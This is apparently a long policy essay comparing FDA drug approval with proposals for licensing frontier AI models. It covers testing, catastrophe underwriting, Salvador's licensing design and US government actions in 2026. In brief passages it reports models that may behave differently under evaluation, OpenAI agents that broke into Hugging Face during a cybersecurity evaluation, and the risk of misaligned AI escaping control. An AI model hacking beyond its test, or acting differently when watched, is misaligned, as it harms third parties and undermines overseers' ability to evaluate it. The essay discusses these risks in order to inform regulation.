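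This makes the measurement problem look worse than it did in 2024, when Carpenter and Ezell treated such behavior mainly as a concern that researchers had raised. They hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might eventually supplement tests of behavior. To support an approval decision, interpretability would have to show why a model behaved well, which is more than a drug reviewer normally needs to know about a drug.

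### What a regulator can see and stop

Drug firms can't easily hide a clinical trial, because they need hospitals, doctors, patients and the FDA's permission to run one. Carpenter and Ting's assumption that all tests are public is therefore an acceptable simplification for drugs, but the FDA still does not always get the studies it wants. A study of drugs approved in 2008, which Carpenter and Ezell cite, found that five years later firms had completed only 26 of the 85 studies (31 percent) they had promised to do after approval. This fits the theory of the veto fairly well, because once a drug is on sale, the regulator has given up its strongest means of making the firm test it.

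An AI developer can run most tests on its own computers and may not keep full records of them. Carpenter and Ezell describe how a regulator could see only some of a known developer's tests, see every test of the original model but none of a modified version, or never learn that a developer exists.

Selling an unapproved drug is difficult partly because insurers pay only for recognized products. Some marginal trade continues, for instance in nutritional supplements, but a company could hardly build a major business on a secret drug. Unapproved AI development is most likely to be detected at the data center, because a large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that the company supplying the computers might notice it.

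Anthropic's figures weaken that hope. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) called them bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since dangerous models might soon come from unmonitored computers. Another participant replied that the statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Even so, as algorithms became more efficient, capable models would gradually need less compute than whatever threshold inspectors chose.

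Approval at the point of release may also come too late. A drug that fails in trials can sit on a shelf with little risk of theft and misuse, but someone could steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, during development, and a model can do damage during testing. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the incident outside the scope of regulation. Carpenter and Ezell had already asked whether a regulator should approve large training runs, or even the operation of large data centers.

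A national AI regulator could not expect as much control as the FDA has over a new drug, because people can download capable models made in other countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best commercial models available to the public. If an AI review took 19 months, like the average FDA drug review in 2001, and the gap stayed the same, people could download a model as capable as the one under review more than a year before the regulator decided. A veto could still hold back the most capable models for a few months, and benchmark scores may not measure dangerous abilities well.

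### Learning to regulate

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but they insist that nothing in their argument "should be construed as an impossibility result." They are hopeful mostly because of the history of drug regulation. The FDA gained its veto in stages, and its methods developed over decades along with pharmacology and statistics. The agency is still changing those methods, and now approves many drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, rather than waiting to see whether patients live longer.

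Lighter rules could therefore come first. If developers had to register their models, report test results and disclose accidents, regulators would learn which definitions work and which tests predict trouble. Countries could also learn from one another. After the United Kingdom set up an AI safety institute, the United States, Japan and Canada created similar bodies.

Carpenter and Ezell also respond to the fear that countries will compete by weakening their rules. European governments long accepted weaker trials, summaries instead of full data, and lower approval standards for drugs. Europe later moved toward the stricter American approach, and many observers now consider its drug regulation tougher than that of the United States.

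The European case shows that countries don't always compete by weakening their rules, but it gives less assurance that they would follow a strict AI regulator. A European drug company that wanted American customers had to satisfy the FDA, so it had a reason to run the stricter trials anyway. The United States may lack this advantage in AI, because a developer that gives its model away has no such reason to comply.

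The authors acknowledge that the biggest weakness of gradual learning is that the worst harms from AI might create conditions that are hard to escape. In that case, strict regulation may need to come before regulators can learn from experience. Lawmakers often improved drug law after disasters, such as the sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937, that left the country able to respond. Anyone relying on the same process for AI has to assume that the first serious accidents will also be small enough to learn from.

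### Estimating disasters that have not happened

In later work, Carpenter looks for a way to learn about disasters before they happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group should invent detailed catastrophe scenarios and another should estimate their likelihood and cost. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows." Each new scenario moves a catastrophe from the third category to the second.

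Their starting example is a scenario that the US Treasury sent to insurers. A car bomb containing radioactive cesium explodes at a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a given wind speed and direction. No such attack had occurred, but the detail allows an insurer to work out which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. An insurer could not do this with a scenario described only as "a terrorist uses AI".

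The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a scenario as a chain of events, with the people and machines involved at each point.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. They also update their estimates for any real catastrophes that occur in the meantime.
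4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the scenario and the revised figures.
6. It writes another scenario and starts again.

The mathematics comes from insurance. Losses from a given type of event arrive as sudden jumps, at an average rate of λ per year and with an average size of ξ, so the expected loss is λ × ξ per year. For real events, analysts can estimate λ by counting the events and dividing by the years observed, and ξ by averaging the losses. For imagined events, the underwriters have to supply both numbers. The agency's total is

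λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined).

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who does no organized speculation and has only a probability π of thinking of each imagined event. On average, that analyst's total is too low by (1 − π) × λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined). If underwriters give a scenario a 1 percent chance per year and estimate the damage at $200 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of the scenario would count $0.5 billion of that on average and miss the other $1.5 billion.

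But the comparison uses the underwriters' estimate as its benchmark, so it can't show that the estimate is correct. The model assumes that mistakes about the size of a loss average out to zero, so they make the results less precise but don't bias them. In real insurance, claims eventually expose a bad estimate, but a hypothetical catastrophe produces no claims, so a whole profession could be wrong in the same direction for years.

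Carpenter and colleagues consider one version of this problem, in which exaggerated fears push the total past a "red line" and lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. They propose keeping the underwriters separate from the scenario writers, so that the underwriters can assign a very low probability to a frightening but implausible story. That works if the underwriters become more skeptical as the imagined disaster grows. If they share the writers' fears, writing scenarios can produce a false alarm that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided.

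Under the paper's model, the agency should keep writing scenarios as long as the expected benefit of another one exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. Another scenario can improve the estimate of risk and may reveal a point at which someone could interrupt the chain of events. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist asks an AI model for a nerve agent and then makes it in a laboratory. Writing out these steps suggests monitoring for such requests and, when one appears, checking the laboratories that hold the necessary materials.

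Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They treat catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may encourage more, and a failed power grid can bring down other systems. Published scenarios might help attackers, and a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might choose harms that people had not imagined, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret. An analyst who has worked through many scenarios may also become too confident about the ones still missing.

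### The terrorism insurance proposal

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed a practical version in the online publication AI Frontiers. They want the US government to copy its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Under the program, the government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with private insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has run a yearly "data call," in which it describes an attack and asks insurers what they would lose. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider.

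All but the smallest insurers in the program have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent of the relevant firms respond. More than 700 companies participated, according to a 2017 estimate, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise run by the insurance market Lloyd's. Running the whole terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in total losses.

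One objection is that a data call describes one limited attack, whereas an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others. Carpenter and colleagues accept that scaling up would be hard, but reply that much of the damage would be familiar to insurers, since a biological or cyber attack destroys the same things whether or not the attackers used AI. They also note that insuring against terrorism seemed hopeless in the autumn of 2001.

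Insurers answering the data calls report losses but not probabilities (ξ but not λ in the notation of *Dark Speculation*). Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters, but insurers can't do that if they are asked only for losses. An AI version would also need to include probabilities, and insurers have the least experience to draw on in estimating those.

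Loss estimates alone would help a government decide whether it needs approval regulation. A plausible loss of $240 billion is more than most companies could pay, which would weaken the case for relying on lawsuits. A regulator that already had a veto could use the scenarios to decide which dangers developers must test for, and the loss figures to decide which tests matter most.

To decide whether to approve a particular model, the regulator needs to know how much the model adds to the chance of a catastrophe, and an underwriter's estimate for the catastrophe as a whole doesn't separate this out. A 2024 RAND exercise, which *Dark Speculation* discusses, came closer to measuring this. Teams of researchers playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. A regulator would have to repeat such an exercise for each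 new model and each serious scenario, and would still have no results for scenarios nobody had written.

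## Licensing proposals and government review of AI models in practice

Comparisons between AI and drugs predate today's chatbots. The lawyer Andrew Tutt published *An FDA for Algorithms* in 2017. In May 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus told a Senate subcommittee that he favored an FDA-like regime for AI products released on a large scale. He borrowed the veto before release and the weighing of risks against benefits from drug law. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes his testimony. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval in October 2026.

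In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop studied in detail how the FDA oversees a product throughout its life and drew lessons for foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other AI products. They examined the FDA's power to refuse approval and the other powers that support it. The FDA can inspect a drug company's data and systems at will, and firms must report failures and harms to a central registry.

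Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West, who wrote the AI Now report, found the phrase "FDA for AI" too crude and endorsed no new agency. They valued the FDA mainly for making companies produce knowledge. Drug firms had little reason to find out how their products worked until an agency demanded evidence, and AI developers are in much the same position now. This is close to Carpenter and Ting's result that a firm tests its product because the agency can reject it. Lenhart and Myers West also wanted developers to prove that their products work, since nobody can weigh a product's harms against unmeasured benefits.

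But they thought approval suited finished applications better than foundation models. A reviewer can check whether a program reads X-rays accurately, but a general model has no single use to check, and nobody can list all its possible harms in advance. For those models, AI Now suggested looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. Most later proposals have still focused on general models.

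### A licensing system in detail

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a complete procedure, run by an imaginary Federal AI Administration. Salvador took some features from drug trials but based the design mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The agency would judge safety and security but, unlike the FDA, not whether the product works.

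A developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use. Any model above 10²⁶ operations enters the process, and the regulator can also require a smaller one to enter if its design is unusual.

Before training begins, the developer must obtain a training authorization. In its application, the developer describes the model and its data, gives a schedule, and predicts the model's performance at several points during training, with a margin of error. It must also show that its safety measures and data centers are good enough for a model of that ability. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this. The nearest equivalent at the FDA is the permission a firm needs before giving a new compound to people, although the compound already exists by that stage.

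During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model and compares the results with its predictions. If the model is far more capable than expected, the board can pause the run. Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the world's best models a third of the way through training. Overestimating the model's ability is also costly, because the developer then pays for security it doesn't need.

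Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a list of requirements for the finished model, called the certification basis. The regulator takes the lead on the list, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement. The FAA's requirements are very exact. For example, a two-engine airplane must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet above the runway. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For an AI model, the list might include a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test of bias.

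The developer then runs the experiments, using methods that bring out the model's worst behavior. The regulator gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without revealing which ones. If the model fails, the developer can alter it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it in a more limited setting. Once the board is satisfied, it issues a deployment card that sets the conditions of release and makes any other use illegal. The developer's later duties include retesting the model regularly, giving notice of further fine-tuning, reporting incidents and allowing inspections. The regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate.

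Salvador chose aviation partly for its safety record, since only two people died on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX abroad, which killed 346 people. Salvador does cite the 737 MAX as a warning, because Boeing won an exemption from one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems.

The analogy is also weak because a frontier AI regulator would lack the advantages that aircraft and drug regulators have. Aircraft engineers understand fairly well which properties make an airplane safe, so they can list them. Drug reviewers often understand less about how a product works, but they can learn from trials what happens to patients. Salvador therefore counts writing a complete list of the properties that make an AI model safe, and proving that a model has them, among the "deep" challenges that need much more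 work. Another is stopping a developer from using an uncertified model inside its own company.

The compute threshold is another serious problem. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the cost of training a model with the abilities implied by 10²⁶ operations would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. A fixed threshold could then cover more developers than the regulator could handle. It would also have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, unless the regulator called them in for review.

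### Anthropic's request to Congress

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the federal government should have the power to block dangerous model releases. He called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and let the government block or delay those that pose catastrophic risks.

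The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this plan to FAA testing and contrasts it with OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release. OpenAI had therefore moved some way from the position in Altman's 2023 testimony. Anthropic's plan seems closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 one, because it lets the government object but doesn't clearly require approval before every release.

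### The case against licensing

The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, called AI licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation." *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* supports this objection by noting that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. The essay also makes Miller's argument about unnoticed delays, and calls the people who died waiting for drugs an "invisible graveyard."

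The comparison of timescales overstates how much of the delay the regulator causes, because those years include discovering the compound and running the trials. But even the FDA's own review, which takes 6 to 10 months, would be very long for an AI model, so Salvador proposes that the two sides settle the requirements during training.

As with AIDS drugs, though, some delays would be highly visible. Many of the millions of people who already use AI services would notice if officials held back a new version, although a product that a discouraged start-up never built would go unnoticed.

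A second objection is that licensing protects the leading companies. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could pass it. It says the plan would likely hurt developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. These developers would have particular trouble with a rule that let the government reverse a release, because nobody can recall a model from every computer it has been downloaded to.

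In Carpenter's models, large firms can do well under a neutral regulator, so an advantage for incumbents would not prove capture. But the advantage would hurt smaller rivals just as much whether or not capture caused it. Salvador considers this easy to solve with subsidies and expects few small firms to be above the compute threshold anyway, but more could cross it as training gets cheaper. Carpenter's historical evidence against capture also applies poorly to AI, because drug companies fought the FDA's new powers, whereas the heads of two leading AI companies have asked for licensing or something close to it.

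The third objection is political. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which might start with safety but extend to what a model may say. In the Panalba case, the courts restrained the FDA until it put in writing what counted as evidence, and then supported it. This suggests that written standards and judicial review can both restrain and strengthen a regulator. Courts might require both for AI anyway if they treat releasing a model as protected speech. But the FDA's history does not justify a veto without these safeguards, and the US government began using such a veto in 2026.

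### The American record in 2026

The Trump administration came to office opposed to AI regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at cybersecurity work, including tasks useful to hackers. The next month Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, spoke of vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug."

Later in May the White House prepared an executive order and then postponed it. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, report that technology leaders had already assembled for the signing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with other partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 days.

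President Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on June 2. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to create classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access and to work with officials to choose their first outside users, called trusted partners. The order does not make release depend on the test results, and it includes a clause stating that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to an essay in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing this way without statutory support.

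Ten days later, and two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department imposed export controls. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The controls led to the removal of both models from public access, including for Americans. The department lifted the last of the controls on June 30, according to a letter from several senators that Senator Warner's office (2026) published, and the models returned the next day.

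On June 26, while those controls were still in force, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for the limit. Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

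The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The center opposes the administration on most issues, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached the same conclusion from the political right. The argument is weaker because OpenAI agreed to a request, and outsiders don't know what would have happened if it had refused. But the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier gave OpenAI good reason not to refuse.

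The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. On August 4, the senators acknowledged that the security concerns might be real but objected to standards that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable." In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were still withholding the framework.

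A more public arrangement began on September 29, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know all the standards.

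The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes state laws in California and New York that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes an Illinois law that also requires annual independent audits from 2028. None of these three laws requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

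### Testing and reputation without published standards

The federal measures of 2026 mostly supplied either required testing or a veto, but not a veto based on the results of required tests:

| Measure | Must the developer test or undergo an audit? | Can the government stop a release? | Public standard for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval since 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Certified Safe* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
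| June 2 order | No, access is voluntary | No | No |
| Export controls on Anthropic | No known requirement | Yes, in effect | No |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No known requirement | Apparently | No |
| September accord | Audit, by voluntary commitment | No | No |

In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm knows what result will satisfy the regulator. An AI developer that doesn't know this may run many tests merely because it suspects officials care about the results. Suppose releasing an AI model is worth $100 million to the developer, a test costs $2 million, and the AI model has an even chance of passing. If failing does no harm to the developer's case, the test is worth running when passing raises the chance of permission by more than 4 percentage points, because 0.5 × 0.04 × $100 million = $2 million.

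The veto gives developers no reason, however, to test for dangers that they think officials will ignore. The June order covers only cybersecurity, so it gives them a reason to study hacking but much less reason to study biological weapons or whether a model will escape human control. Lobbying may also raise their chance of getting permission for less money than testing does.

It makes sense to keep some of the tests secret, because a developer that knew every question could train its model to pass. Salvador also wants the regulator to build up a private collection of tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes combining classified tests with a public measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. The June order lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, but doesn't specify what result would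 be good enough.

Secrecy also makes the government's decisions hard to judge afterwards. Anthropic's models were under export controls for eighteen days. The company may have fixed a serious danger in that time, or the controls may have been a wrong rejection that officials quietly corrected. The public record doesn't show which, so an agency can't build a reputation for good judgment on a case like this.

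It is also unclear which agency would get the credit. The NSA decides which models are covered and probably has the strongest technical reputation of the bodies involved, but its tests are classified. The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models under a law written for exports. Under the order, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security help design the framework, in consultation with the White House chief of staff. The Center for American Progress points out that under secret rules an administration could name its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's. The government would find it hard to prove that no official had done this, even if none had.

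The outside auditors might earn their own reputation if they publish their findings. But the companies hire the auditors, who have no power to stop a release.

The FDA also improvised in its early years, but it was a single agency with its own scientists, acting under a public statute. When Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, Merrell knew who was objecting and what evidence she wanted, and newspapers reported both a year later.
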